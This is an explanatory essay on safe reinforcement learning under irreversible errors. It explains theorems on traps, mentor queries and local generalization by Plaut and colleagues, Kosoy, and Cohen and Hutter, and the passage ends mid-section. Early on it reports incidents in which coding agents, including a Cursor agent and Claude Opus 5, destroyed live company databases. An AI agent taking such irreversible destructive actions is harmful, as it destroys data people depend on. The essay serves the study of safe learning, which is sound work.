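# Do Real Deployment Domains Satisfy the Assumptions Behind Safe-Learning Guarantees?

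## Why learning without irreversible mistakes needs assumptions

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, chooses actions, observes what follows and adjusts its later choices. Most of the theory assumes that later success can make up for a mistake. A smaller body of work studies whether an agent can still learn to perform well when some mistakes are irreversible. Several theorems show that it can under certain conditions, for instance that a competent person or system answers the agent's questions and that similar situations call for similar actions. Whether robots, clinical systems and software agents meet those conditions is an empirical question.

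A robotaxi might reach a junction where the lights are out and a road worker's gesture could mean either "go" or "wait". A hospital system that recommends doses of a blood thinner might encounter a patient whose kidney values fall outside the range of all earlier patients. Too high a dose risks a fatal bleed, and too low a dose risks a stroke. A coding agent, a language model that writes and runs commands on a computer, might be about to reset a database that could be either a disposable test copy or the live one.

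The robotaxi and the dose are illustrations, but coding agents have erased databases that people needed. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reported in April that an agent in the code editor Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds. In July, according to *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it, and backups saved only part of the data.

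*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls an error a catastrophe, whatever its size, if good performance afterwards cannot make up for it. Overdosing one patient counts, because treating later patients well does not undo the harm.

### Situations, policies and regret

At each decision, the agent faces a situation, which mathematical papers call a "state" or "input". For the dosing system, the situation is the patient's weight, laboratory values and other medicines. The agent then picks an action, here a dose. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each situation. The horizon, $T$, is the number of decisions over which the guarantee has to hold.

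The standard model that combines these is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of the possible situations, the available actions, a reward for each decision (usually a number between 0 and 1) and a transition rule. The transition rule gives the probability of each next situation based only on the present situation and action. Actions therefore affect later situations, just as today's dose affects the patient's condition tomorrow.

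Regret is the agent's shortfall against some reference. Most papers take the best possible policy as the reference. Plaut and colleagues take a mentor, the person or system that the agent can ask, who may be less than perfect:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\mathbb{E}[M_t]-\mathbb{E}[A_t]\big)$$

Here $A_t$ is the reward the agent earns at decision $t$, in the situation its own earlier actions have led to. $M_t$ is the reward the mentor would have earned at decision $t$ by acting alone from the same start, in whatever situation the mentor had reached by then. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over chance. Because the two sequences of situations are separate, if the agent drives into a ditch at the first decision, the formula still compares it with a mentor who is on the road.

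A typical theorem guarantees sublinear regret, meaning it grows more slowly than the number of decisions $T$, so the average loss per decision goes to zero. Regret of $\sqrt{T}$, for example, is 100 over ten thousand decisions and 1,000 over a million, so the average loss per decision falls from 1% of the maximum reward to 0.1%.

### Heaven or Hell

Suppose an agent has two actions and no information about either. One leads to a situation with a reward of 1 forever, the other to a situation with a reward of 0 forever, and the agent can't leave either one. Plaut and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. No agent that can learn only by trying actions can reliably solve it.

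The proof compares two worlds that differ only in which action leads to Heaven and which leads to Hell. Before its first decision, the agent has seen nothing that distinguishes them, so it takes Action 1 with the same probability $p$ in both. Its expected regret against a mentor who goes to Heaven is $p(T-1)$ in the world where Action 1 leads to Hell and $(1-p)(T-1)$ in the other. Whatever $p$ is, the larger of these is at least $(T-1)/2$, so regret grows in proportion to the horizon $T$ in at least one of the worlds. A better algorithm or more computing power would not help, because the agent learns which world it is in only after making the irreversible decision.

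Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives a version in which the agent receives reward until it makes a mistake. In one world, the agent receives a reward of 1 each round it takes action $a$, but taking action $b$ even once moves it to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In the other world, the two actions swap roles. An agent that never takes $b$ therefore acts optimally in the first world but ends up in the zero-reward state in the second. Kosoy calls this state a trap, meaning a state that, once reached, forces regret to grow linearly.

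The coding agent faces nearly the same problem with its reset command, which is the right move on a test copy but destroys the company's records on the live database. Unlike in the simpler example, the agent has clues, such as the server's name, a configuration file or a colleague it could ask. But a clue is useful only if the agent can connect it to the command's consequences, for example by assuming that databases with "test" in their names are disposable. The agent cannot safely check that assumption by running the command.

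### Assuming that errors can be recovered from

Most learning theory assumes that every error is recoverable. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) describes the forms this assumption takes. In bandit problems, where the agent chooses repeatedly among options and its choices do not alter later situations, bounded rewards are enough, because one bad choice can then lose at most a fixed amount of reward. Work on MDPs usually assumes either that someone resets the agent after each episode or that every situation is reachable from every other under some policy. Theorists call an MDP with the second property communicating. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, call it ergodic and describe it informally as "any mistake can be forgiven eventually".

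The proofs depend on the assumption that the algorithm can return from wherever a trial leads. It can then favour whatever it has rarely tried, because the worst result is a limited loss plus whatever it loses while returning. If it can't always return, favouring the untried can lead to mistakes it can't undo. Kosoy notes that algorithms eventually enter every trap they encounter if they achieve sublinear regret by episodic accounting over broad enough classes of environments.

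Recent theory still relies on the assumption that an agent can get from any state to any other. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) presents an algorithm whose regret grows only as the logarithm of $T$, with the best achievable constant, but it works only for communicating MDPs, where this assumption holds. Boone and Tuynman (2025) explain in *Towards Blackwell Optimality* that they make the assumption because an agent has to explore everywhere to learn, so it "should not be punished for ending up trapped in low-reward states". The assumption seems fair for their purpose, which is to find out when data can identify an optimal policy, but it describes physical machines poorly. Moldovan and Abbeel observe that a robot helicopter cannot recover on its own after a crash, and that most physical systems would break before they had explored to any reasonable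 extent.

A less obvious form of the assumption is in the standard used to judge the agent. An agent is called asymptotically optimal if its performance approaches that of the best policy from its current situation, however much it has already lost. *AIXIjs* (2017), which describes a software demonstration of general reinforcement learning, points out that once the agent has fallen into a trap, every policy is optimal, because no policy does better there.

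*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that an agent meeting this lenient standard in every environment a computer could simulate will eventually be destroyed or incapacitated, where incapacitated means that destruction is permanently out of its reach. Suppose the agent has tried some course of action only finitely often. One of those environments matches everything seen so far but gives the maximum reward forever after one more try. The agent cannot neglect that possibility, so it must keep trying everything. If some course of action destroys it with probability at least $\varepsilon$ each time, its chance of surviving $n$ attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which goes to zero. The theorem assumes that the true environment does not offer near-maximal reward forever. It also concerns agents that rule out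 no computable environment in advance, so assumptions that exclude some environments could protect an agent.

### Why a vanishing average allows disaster

Sublinear regret can still allow many serious harms, although with the mentor comparison above it does penalise an agent for entering a trap early. With rewards between 0 and 1, a decision whose harm does not spread to later decisions adds at most one unit of regret. A dosing system that treats a new patient at each decision, kills $\sqrt{T}$ of its $T$ patients and treats the rest perfectly therefore has regret of about $\sqrt{T}$. Over a million patients, that is a thousand deaths and an average regret of 0.1%. As the system treats more patients, the average regret keeps falling even though the number of deaths rises.

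Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, object to the usual goal on these grounds and set a harder one, which requires the total chance of catastrophe over the whole horizon to go to zero. If each of $T$ decisions has a $1/\sqrt{T}$ chance of catastrophe, the average risk vanishes as $T$ grows, but so does the probability of avoiding catastrophe every time, $(1-1/\sqrt{T})^T$. With ten thousand decisions, the risk is 1% each time and the chance of surviving all of them is about $2\times10^{-44}$.

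Average reward per trip can also mislead. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses one per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps through a crowd, where the robot has a 1% chance of being destroyed on each trip. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip and the safe route 80. But a robot that always goes through the crowd has only a 37% chance of completing 100 trips, and because a destroyed robot earns nothing more, the safe route has the higher expected total from the twenty-third trip onward.

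A longer horizon fixes that example but not a second one from the same paper, in which a player starts with 100 and stakes everything on each toss of a fair coin. Heads adds 50% and tails takes 40%, so the expected holding grows by 5% a round. But one head and one tail multiply the stake by $1.5\times0.6=0.9$, so a typical player loses about 5% a round, while a few very lucky ones keep the average up. Baumann and colleagues also describe an experiment in which players trained with proximal policy optimization, a widely used learning algorithm, finished with less than they started with. Like a single player, the owner of a single database gets the result of one run, not the average over many.

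### Three ways out

If some errors are irrecoverable, a safe-learning guarantee needs another assumption that rules out a step in the Heaven or Hell argument. Theorists have found three steps that can be ruled out this way.

One such assumption is prior knowledge of what is safe. In its strongest form, the agent receives the exact list of forbidden actions and has nothing left to learn about safety. Moldovan and Abbeel assume less. Their agent starts with a belief, a probability distribution over the ways its environment might behave, and may use only policies that leave it able to return home with at least a chosen probability $\delta$. Deciding whether such a policy exists is computationally intractable in general, so their algorithm enforces a stricter condition that is tractable to check. The belief must also let the agent use observations of one place to learn about another, because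 it has to learn about dangerous ground before standing on it.

Another is a fallback action, such as stopping, that is safe in every situation. In each round, Liaw and Plaut's agent either abstains for a reward of 0 or commits to an existing policy whose reward is at most 1 and may be arbitrarily negative. The agent learns nothing by abstaining. They prove that a cautious agent does well when situations arrive independently from a fixed distribution, similar situations give similar rewards, and the existing policy works well in familiar situations. They also prove that when every situation is far from the familiar ones, no algorithm achieves sublinear regret, because committing might be right every time or might be ruinous once. As in Heaven or Hell, the agent has no safe way to find the good outcome, although here it can avoid the bad one by abstaining. Other work with fallback actions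 doesn't assume similar rewards, but does assume that the harm in any one step is bounded and that the fallback satisfies the safety constraint with a known margin.

The remaining option is to ask a mentor. Each query to the mentor reveals a good action without the learner having to try it first. Plaut and colleagues prove that, under further assumptions, both regret and the number of queries can be sublinear even where traps exist. Liaw and Plaut object that providing a human supervisor for every deployed system may be impractical.

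These overlap. A guarantee that a stop button is safe is itself prior knowledge. Kosoy goes further and holds that only prior knowledge can overcome the problem. For any task that people can already perform, that knowledge exists, and the difficulty is transferring it to the algorithm, either as a formal specification or through a human in the loop. On that view, a mentor conveys knowledge that nobody has managed to write down. This seems right, and it explains why the mentor theorems need so many conditions, each of which concerns whether the mentor can convey that knowledge to the algorithm.

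### What counts as a test

An assumption is testable once someone has specified the domain, the horizon and what would contradict it. There are then four possible verdicts, and recoverability can illustrate all of them.

The assumption that every error is recoverable holds for an agent that acts only in a simulator, because the simulator returns to its starting state on command.

The assumption that mistakes are recoverable can hold approximately. For example, a database with nightly backups can be restored except for the records written since the last backup. Some bounds tolerate such a gap because they contain a term that grows smoothly with the size of the violation, while others guarantee nothing once the assumption is slightly false. Moldovan and Abbeel built in the first kind of tolerance by requiring return with probability $\delta$ instead of certain return.

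An assumption can also hold without making the guarantee useful. Suppose a workshop can rebuild any crashed helicopter, but rebuilding takes longer than the project lasts. Every situation can then be reached from every other, as the theorems require. But Kosoy points out that regret bounds for trap-free environments include a measure of how bad a non-fatal error can be, and that when recovery takes longer than the horizon, the bound can exceed the worst possible regret, in which case it guarantees nothing.

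The recoverability assumption can also fail, as it does for a helicopter that nobody will rebuild. Theorems that rely on the assumption then no longer apply, but this does not show that the system is unsafe. The delivery robot is safe on its long route, for example, even though those theorems do not cover it because its world contains a trap.

The claim that every error is recoverable is easier to refute than to establish. Because it covers every error, one destroyed database with incomplete backups refutes it for coding agents with that kind of access, though one case doesn't show how often such losses occur. A million car trips without a crash may show that crashes are rare, but they are not evidence that a car could recover from one.

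## How asking for help yields a guarantee

An agent that never asks its mentor for help faces the Heaven or Hell problem again, while one that asks about every decision is as safe as the mentor but needs someone to answer every time. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, by Plaut and colleagues, gives a rule for asking that keeps the agent almost as safe as the mentor, while the share of decisions it asks about falls towards zero. Their later paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, generalizes the proof and extends it from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. The rule depends on several assumptions, and the earlier paper proves that without one of them, every agent that asks rarely will fail in some world.

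### The chance of getting through every decision

At each decision $t$, the agent sees its situation $s_t$, chooses whether to query the mentor, and then acts. Let $\mu_t(s,a)$ be the probability that action $a$ in situation $s$ causes no catastrophe at that decision, given that none has happened before. The probability of getting through all $T$ decisions is the product

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(s_t,a_t)$$

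Because each factor already assumes that nothing went wrong earlier, the decisions need not be independent of one another.

Regret is now the difference between two such products, the mentor's and the agent's:

$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(s_t,\pi^m(s_t))-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(s_t,a_t)$$

Here $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy, so $\pi^m(s_t)$ is the action the mentor would take in situation $s_t$. Both products use the situations the agent meets, whereas the regret for Markov decision processes evaluates the mentor in the situations that the mentor's own actions would lead to.

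The goal is for the expected value of $R_T$ to go to zero as the horizon grows, even though each further decision can add risk. This is possible because the agent knows the horizon in advance and adjusts to it. An agent facing a million decisions uses stricter settings from the first decision than an agent facing a thousand. A small $R_T$ means only that the agent is nearly as safe as its mentor.

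The agent never observes $\mu_t$. After giving a dose, a hospital finds out whether the patient bled, but not how likely a bleed was. Plaut and colleagues therefore let the agent learn only from the mentor's answers. Since $\mu_t$ then cannot influence what the agent does, the same behavior satisfies the bound for every $\mu_t$ that the assumptions allow.

### Carrying an answer over to a similar situation

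A mentor's answer about one patient is of little use unless it also applies to others. The assumption that makes it apply is local generalization. For some number $L$ and all situations $s$ and $s'$,

$$|\mu_t(s,\pi^m(s))-\mu_t(s,\pi^m(s'))|\le L\,\lVert s-s'\rVert$$

The situations are points in $n$-dimensional space, and $\lVert s-s'\rVert$ is the straight-line distance between them. Suppose $s$ is today's patient and $s'$ is a similar patient from last week. The left side compares giving today's patient the dose the mentor would choose today with giving them the dose the mentor chose last week. If $L=0.5$ and the patients are 0.02 apart, reusing last week's dose lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most one percentage point.

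Local generalization differs slightly from Lipschitz continuity, the usual smoothness assumption, which compares the same action in two situations. Plaut and colleagues show that Lipschitz continuity implies local generalization if the mentor always picks the safest action, though with $2L$ in place of $L$. For example, if today's patient gets the dose the mentor chose for last week's patient, Lipschitz continuity means that the dose's safety falls by at most $L$ times the distance between the patients. For last week's patient, that dose was at least as safe as the dose that is safest for today's patient. The safety of this second dose also differs between the patients by at most $L$ times the distance, so using last week's dose today reduces safety by at most $2L$ times the distance. The argument fails for a mentor who sometimes picks a worse action, because that mentor may have treated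 last week's patient badly and today's patient well.

### The rule for asking

The agent needs a known policy class that contains the mentor's policy. Suppose there are only two actions, a full dose and a reduced one. The agent replaces the policy class with a finite list of policies that approximates it, and gives every policy on the list the same weight. In Plaut and colleagues' concrete version, it then does the following at each decision.

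1. It proposes an action at random, in proportion to the weights. If policies with 80% of the total weight recommend a reduced dose, it proposes a reduced dose with probability 80%.
2. It looks through its stored queries for those in which the mentor chose the proposed action, and finds the one closest to the present situation.
3. If that query is farther away than a threshold $\varepsilon$, or if there is no such query, it asks the mentor, takes the mentor's action and stores the situation with the answer.
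4. If the query lies within $\varepsilon$, it takes the proposed action.
5. Separately, with a small fixed probability $k/T$, it asks the mentor in order to update the weights. Every policy that disagrees with the answer has its weight cut to about 37% of what it was, and the agent then rescales all the weights to sum to one.

The stored query has to involve the same action. If the agent proposes a reduced dose and the nearest earlier patient received a full dose, that record is not evidence for the reduced dose, however similar the patients are. The agent then looks for a nearby patient to whom the mentor gave a reduced dose, and asks the mentor if it finds none.

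The random questions in step 5 train the agent to predict the mentor, and the questions in step 3 limit the damage when its prediction is wrong. If the agent asks a random question in a familiar situation, the algorithm as written has it take its own proposed action even when the mentor has just disagreed. A real system would presumably follow the mentor there, but the proof does not require this.

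When there are more than two actions, the agent runs one copy of the learner per action, and each copy predicts whether the mentor would take that action. The bounds then grow in proportion to the number of actions.

### Why the added risk goes to zero

A proposal is a mistake if it differs from what the mentor would do. If the agent's proposal is not a mistake, or if the agent asks for help, it takes the mentor's action and so adds no risk.

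That leaves mistakes on which the agent does not ask. In each of these, it has found a stored situation $s'$ within $\varepsilon$ of the present one, in which the mentor took exactly the proposed action. By local generalization, the action is at most $L\varepsilon$ less safe than the mentor's own choice. So

$$\text{added risk}\;\le\; L\varepsilon\times(\text{number of mistakes})$$

With $L=1$, a threshold of 0.001 and 30 mistakes, the agent's chance of getting through the whole horizon is at most three percentage points below the mentor's.

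This sum also bounds the difference between the two products. If the mentor is certain to get through two decisions and the agent has a 90% chance at each, the products differ by $1-0.81=0.19$, and the separate differences add up to 0.2. Plaut and colleagues prove by induction that the difference between the products never exceeds the sum, for any number of decisions, provided that the agent is never safer than the mentor. Steps where the agent is safer can only reduce the difference between the products.

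#### How many mistakes

The number of mistakes depends on how rich the policy class is, as measured by its VC dimension $d$, the largest number of situations on which policies in the class can produce every combination of two actions. The theorem also requires some randomness in the situations. They must be $\sigma$-smooth, meaning that no set of situations ever has more than $1/\sigma$ times its probability under a fixed baseline distribution. If the mentor answered at every decision, the agent would make on the order of $d\log T+1/\sigma$ mistakes. If an adversary picks the situations without any randomness, the proof uses a stricter measure of richness, the Littlestone dimension, and the number of mistakes is at most that dimension.

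The mentor actually answers only about $k$ random training questions, so each one has to stand in for $T/k$ decisions. The bound on mistakes grows by that factor:

$$\text{mistakes}\;\lesssim\;\frac{T}{k}\left(d\log k+\frac{1}{\sigma}\right)$$

#### How many questions

The agent asks questions for three reasons. It asks about $k$ of them at random. It also asks when it proposes the wrong action and finds no nearby example of that action, which happens at most as many times as it makes mistakes. Finally, it asks when it proposes the right action but has no nearby example of it yet.

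Any two situations in this last group for which the mentor's action is the same must be more than $\varepsilon$ apart. Otherwise, the agent would have found the earlier one when it met the later one and would not have asked. This spacing limits how many such situations can fit in a region. If $D$ is the largest distance between any two situations the agent meets, the limit is roughly $(D/\varepsilon)^n$, times a constant that depends on $n$. If $\varepsilon$ is a tenth of $D$, that is 10 questions on a line, 100 in a plane and 1,000 in three dimensions, ignoring the constant.

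The agent can ask about two nearly identical patients if it proposes the wrong dose for the second, so Plaut and colleagues warn against claiming that all the queried situations are $\varepsilon$ apart. The proof therefore counts wrong proposals separately.

#### Choosing the threshold

A smaller threshold makes each mistake cheaper but requires more questions. Plaut and colleagues balance the two by setting $\varepsilon=T^{-1/(n+1)}$ and $k=T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. Substituting these into the bounds gives

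$$\text{added risk}\in O\!\left(L\,T^{-\frac{1}{2n+2}}\Big(d\log T+\tfrac1\sigma\Big)\right)$$

$$\text{queries}\in O\!\left(T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}\Big(d+\tfrac1\sigma+\mathbb{E}[D^n]\Big)\right)$$

where $O(\cdot)$ leaves out constant factors. In one dimension, the added risk shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/4}$ and the queries grow as $T^{3/4}$. Both bounds get worse as the number of dimensions increases, and in ten dimensions the queries grow as $T^{21/22}$, which is barely slower than $T$ itself.

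The same arithmetic shows that the guarantee depends on the mentor's policy being in the class. If it isn't, the standard bounds allow on the order of $\sqrt{T}$ mistakes even if the mentor answers every time. The threshold would then have to shrink faster than $1/\sqrt{T}$ for the added risk to go to zero. Covering a two-dimensional space that finely takes more than $(\sqrt{T})^2=T$ questions, so the bound would no longer rule out asking every time.

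### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

A dosing system that avoids catastrophe may still treat its patients poorly. The later theorem also covers reward. It applies to a Markov decision process where some situations can't be reached from others and nobody resets the agent. Regret is again how much less reward the agent earns than the mentor, when each follows its own path.

The algorithm does not change. The proof introduces a third quantity, $B_t$, the reward that the mentor would earn at decision $t$ if placed in the agent's situation. With $M_t$ and $A_t$ for the mentor's and the agent's own rewards, as before,

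$$\mathrm{Reg}(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\mathbb{E}[M_t]-\mathbb{E}[B_t]\big)+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\mathbb{E}[B_t]-\mathbb{E}[A_t]\big)$$

The right-hand sum is the loss from taking worse actions than the mentor would in the same situations. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so each mistake adds at most 1 to this sum, and the sum is no larger than the number of mistakes.

The left-hand sum is the loss from having ended up in worse situations. To bound it, Plaut and colleagues measure how far the agent's path has drifted from the mentor's. For any set $X$ of situations, they compare the probability that the mentor is in $X$ at decision $t$ with the probability that the agent is, and take the largest gap over all sets. The gap starts at zero and can widen only when the agent departs from the mentor's action, because otherwise the same rule moves both paths forward.

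The remaining step uses the fact that the agent never observes $\mu_t$. Pick a set $X$ and define $\mu_t(s,a)$ as the probability that action $a$ in situation $s$ leads into $X$. This has nothing to do with catastrophe in the ordinary sense, but the bound on added risk holds for every $\mu_t$ that satisfies local generalization, so it holds for this one. The total widening over the whole horizon is therefore at most the bound on added risk, here called $R$. The left-hand sum is then at most $R$ at each decision and $T\times R$ overall:

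$$\mathrm{Reg}(T)\;\le\;(\text{number of mistakes})+T\,R$$

Since $R$ shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$, the regret grows roughly as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, which is sublinear. The total added risk $R$ has to go to zero because the regret bound multiplies it by $T$. If $R$ stayed constant, $T\,R$ would grow in proportion to the horizon and the bound would guarantee nothing.

In Heaven or Hell, the agent has no stored queries at its first decision, so it asks for help and follows the mentor to Heaven. Plaut and colleagues believe theirs is the first sublinear regret guarantee for an infinite set of situations in which some errors are permanent. They add that avoiding catastrophe in one particular world does not bring high reward in that world. For example, a robot that stays parked avoids collisions but delivers nothing. Their result concerns algorithms that can avoid catastrophe in every world,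 and under every definition of catastrophe, that the assumptions allow.

The extension has a price, because local generalization must now hold for the transition rule $P$:

$$\lVert P(s,\pi^m(s))-P(s,\pi^m(s'))\rVert_{TV}\le L\,\lVert s-s'\rVert$$

The left side is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two actions give to any set of next situations. It includes harmless differences in where the actions lead. Suppose a warehouse robot moves exactly as commanded, and its mentor passes a pillar on the left from some positions and on the right from neighbouring ones. Both routes are safe, but they never lead to the same next position, so the left side equals 1 and the formula requires the neighbouring positions to be at least $1/L$ apart. Positions on either side of the switch can be much closer than that, so the robot could satisfy the assumption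 for avoiding catastrophe and still fail the one for reward. Noise in the robot's movements would make the two sets of outcomes overlap, which would reduce the left side and therefore the required distance.

### Worlds in which asking rarely is fatal

Local generalization and a perfect mentor are not enough for a guarantee. Plaut and colleagues prove this with a family of worlds that have two actions and in which each situation is a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

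Suppose the interval is divided into equal sections, and a separate coin toss decides which of two actions is correct in each section. The correct action carries no risk. The wrong action's risk rises with slope $L$ from zero at one edge of the section to a peak in the middle, then falls at the same rate to zero at the other edge. The peak is $L/2$ divided by the number of sections. Local generalization therefore holds, even when the correct action changes from one section to the next. Because the coin tosses are independent, asking about one section gives no information about the others.

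In an example with $L=1$, an agent makes a million decisions across 10,000 sections and asks 100 questions, which cover at most 100 of the sections. About 990,000 decisions fall in the other sections, where the agent can only guess, and about 495,000 of those guesses are wrong. A wrong action has an average risk of 1 in 40,000, so the risks add up to about 12.4 and the agent's chance of survival is about $e^{-12.4}$, or roughly 4 in a million. The mentor knows the correct action everywhere and is certain to survive.

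Each mistake in this world carries at most a 1-in-20,000 risk. The agent fails because it makes so many mistakes, and it can find out which of its habits are wrong only by asking in each section.

The proof sets the number of sections to the geometric mean of the number of questions and the number of decisions, which here is $\sqrt{100\times1{,}000{,}000}=10{,}000$. With few sections, the agent could ask once in each. With a million, the wrong action would be so nearly harmless that an agent choosing it every time would still survive with a probability of at least about 61%. An agent that asked 10,000 questions could cover all 10,000 sections, but it would then face a different world with 100,000 sections, where its chance of survival would be about one in three. As the horizon grows, that chance falls to zero for any agent whose number of questions grows more slowly than the number of decisions,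 even if the agent knows $L$ and the entire sequence of situations in advance. Plaut and colleagues write in their abstract that an agent either queries "at a linear rate" or is nearly guaranteed to cause catastrophe.

This conclusion does not apply to the main theorem because the theorem limits the mentor's policy class. With 10,000 independent coin tosses, the class of possible mentor policies has VC dimension 10,000, and that dimension grows with the horizon. In a class of fixed dimension, the mentor's answer in one place constrains what the mentor can do elsewhere.

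A second algorithm in the same paper shows how much such a constraint can help when situations are points on a line. Suppose the mentor's policy divides the line into at most $K$ stretches with one action each. The agent cuts the line into short intervals of length $1/g$, asks once in each interval it enters, and reuses the answer there. Once it has used an interval $T/g$ times, it splits the interval in half and asks again in any half that has no answer yet. Mistakes can occur only in intervals that contain a point where the mentor switches actions, and at most $K-1$ such points exist. The added risk is at most $2LKT/g^2$. With $L=1$, two stretches, a million decisions and $g=T^{3/4}$, the added risk is at most 0.4%, and the agent asks about at most 16% of its decisions if all situations lie between 0 and 1. The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the situations and the agent doesn't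 know $L$ or $K$.

The guarantee also fails without local generalization. Suppose every departure from the mentor's action is immediately fatal. Plaut and colleagues prove that no algorithm with sublinear queries can then reliably avoid every mistake, even when the VC dimension is finite and the situations are smooth. Like the result about sections, this concerns the worst case allowed by the remaining assumptions. A particular hospital or warehouse may be less dangerous, but the safety guarantee would not apply there.

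### Guarantees that start from a belief about the world

Two earlier results do without distances between situations. They start from a probability distribution over what the world might be like.

Kosoy assumes finitely many situations, actions and hypotheses. Each hypothesis describes how the world responds to actions and how the mentor behaves, and one hypothesis is true. In every situation, the mentor must never take an action that destroys long-run value, such as entering a trap, and must take a best long-run action with at least some fixed probability. Otherwise, it may act at random.

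From time to time, Kosoy's agent draws a hypothesis according to its current belief and plans as if that hypothesis were true. Before acting, it checks whether the mentor would sometimes take the planned action under every hypothesis it still considers possible. If so, the action must be safe, because the mentor takes only safe actions. If not, the agent lets the mentor act and watches, which helps it tell the hypotheses apart. The uncertainty over $N$ hypotheses is limited, starting at $\ln N$, so the agent cannot need to watch the mentor many times. The agent also discards hypotheses that have become very improbable, which leaves a small chance that it discards the true one.

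This argument depends on both conditions on the mentor. If the mentor sometimes entered traps, an action it might take would not necessarily be safe. If the mentor never took the best action, the agent could not use this check to confirm that the action was safe.

Kosoy measures regret against the best possible policy, not against the mentor, so the agent can become better than its mentor. In a world without traps, a mentor who picks actions at random can satisfy Kosoy's conditions, even though an agent that merely imitated this mentor would do badly. Plaut and colleagues, by contrast, can allow a mentor with a small risk of catastrophe, but the agent roughly inherits that risk.

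Kosoy discounts future rewards by a factor $\gamma$ per step, so the effective horizon is $1/(1-\gamma)$. The worst-case regret bound grows as the 3/4 power of that horizon. It also contains a factor of about $N^{3/2}$, where $N$ is the number of hypotheses, and this factor is about 1,000 for 100 hypotheses. Plaut and colleagues describe the bound as growing linearly with the number of situations, but Kosoy states it in terms of the number of hypotheses and leaves a version based on situations to future work. Their broader objection holds, because an agent in a finite world can eventually ask about every situation, whereas a car or a hospital system may never meet exactly the same situation twice.

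Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, allow far more general worlds, in which the next observation can depend on the entire history. Their agent has separate beliefs over a countable class of world-models, which must include the true world, and a countable class of mentor policies, which must include the mentor's true policy. Both classes can be extremely broad, and Cohen and Hutter suggest a class of world-models large enough to make the assumption about the world "innocuous".

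The agent ranks its world-models by probability and keeps the most probable ones until they account for, say, 95% of its belief. It picks the policy with the best worst-case value across those models. This pessimism discourages untried actions, because they often turn out badly in at least one plausible model. To decide whether to ask for help, the agent draws one world-model and one mentor policy from its beliefs and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. It asks if the result exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case value is zero.

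Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually becomes at least as valuable as the mentor's and that the probability that the agent asks for help goes to zero. They also prove that, for any event within a chosen class of complexity, designers can make the agent pessimistic enough that, with a probability as close to 1 as they like, it never causes that event for the first time. The designers don't have to be able to describe the event. However, the guarantee no longer applies to an event once the mentor has caused it.

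Here the mentor instead sets a minimum for how well the agent performs, while pessimism provides the safety. The guarantee depends mostly on the safety result, because the performance result compares agent and mentor from whatever history the agent has already reached. Plaut and colleagues group the performance result with others that do not count earlier errors. Cohen and Hutter also say they cannot ensure that the agent's beliefs are tractable to compute.

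Plaut and colleagues avoid that computation, but their algorithm is also impractical. It replaces the policy class with a finite list that can contain up to $(41T)^d$ policies, or about $7\times10^{22}$ for a million decisions and a VC dimension of 3.

They also write that their agent begins with no prior knowledge. This is true of the environment, but someone has to supply a policy class that contains the mentor's policy, and a measure of distance under which similar situations call for similar actions. Their theorem is therefore consistent with Kosoy's view that avoiding traps takes prior knowledge, but it requires knowledge about the mentor and about similarity rather than about the environment. This may well be easier to provide, since a hospital can probably describe the general form of its dosing rules more readily than all the ways its patients might respond.

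### Where the proof uses each assumption

The table covers the two theorems of Plaut and colleagues, for avoiding catastrophe and for reward.

| Assumption | Step that uses it | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| The mentor almost always acts safely | Going from "nearly as safe as the mentor" to "safe" | The bound still holds, but the agent can inherit the mentor's catastrophes |
| The mentor answers before the agent has to act | A mistaken proposal adds no risk if the agent asks | The agent must act in an unfamiliar situation, where a mistake can cost more than $L\varepsilon$ |
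| The mentor follows one fixed policy | Reusing stored answers and updating the weights | An old answer may no longer match what the mentor would do |
| The known policy class contains the mentor's policy | Keeping the number of mistakes far below $\sqrt{T}$ | In two or more dimensions, the bound no longer rules out asking every time |
| The class has finite VC dimension and situations are smooth, or it has finite Littlestone dimension | Bounding the number of mistakes | The class may allow independent sections, where rare questions make catastrophe nearly certain |
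| Local generalization holds for the risk of catastrophe | Limiting the cost of a mistake to $L\varepsilon$ | A single mistake in a familiar situation can be fatal |
| Local generalization holds for the transition rule | Bounding the drift between the agent's path and the mentor's | The agent may avoid catastrophe, but the guarantee on reward fails |
| The agent can compute distances exactly | Comparing the nearest stored query with $\varepsilon$ | If distances come out too small, it relies on answers that do not apply; if too large, it asks needlessly |
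| Situations stay within a limited region of few dimensions | Counting the questions needed to cover the space, about $(D/\varepsilon)^n$ | The number of questions approaches the number of decisions |
| The agent observes everything that determines the mentor's action and the next situation | Treating the mentor's action as a function of the situation, and tracking the drift | Two situations can look identical and still call for different actions |

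## Whether the mentor acts safely

Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that the agent will be almost as safe as its mentor, who may be imperfect. If the agent inherits from the mentor even a slight risk of catastrophe on each decision, a catastrophe becomes nearly certain over enough decisions.

### How a small risk compounds

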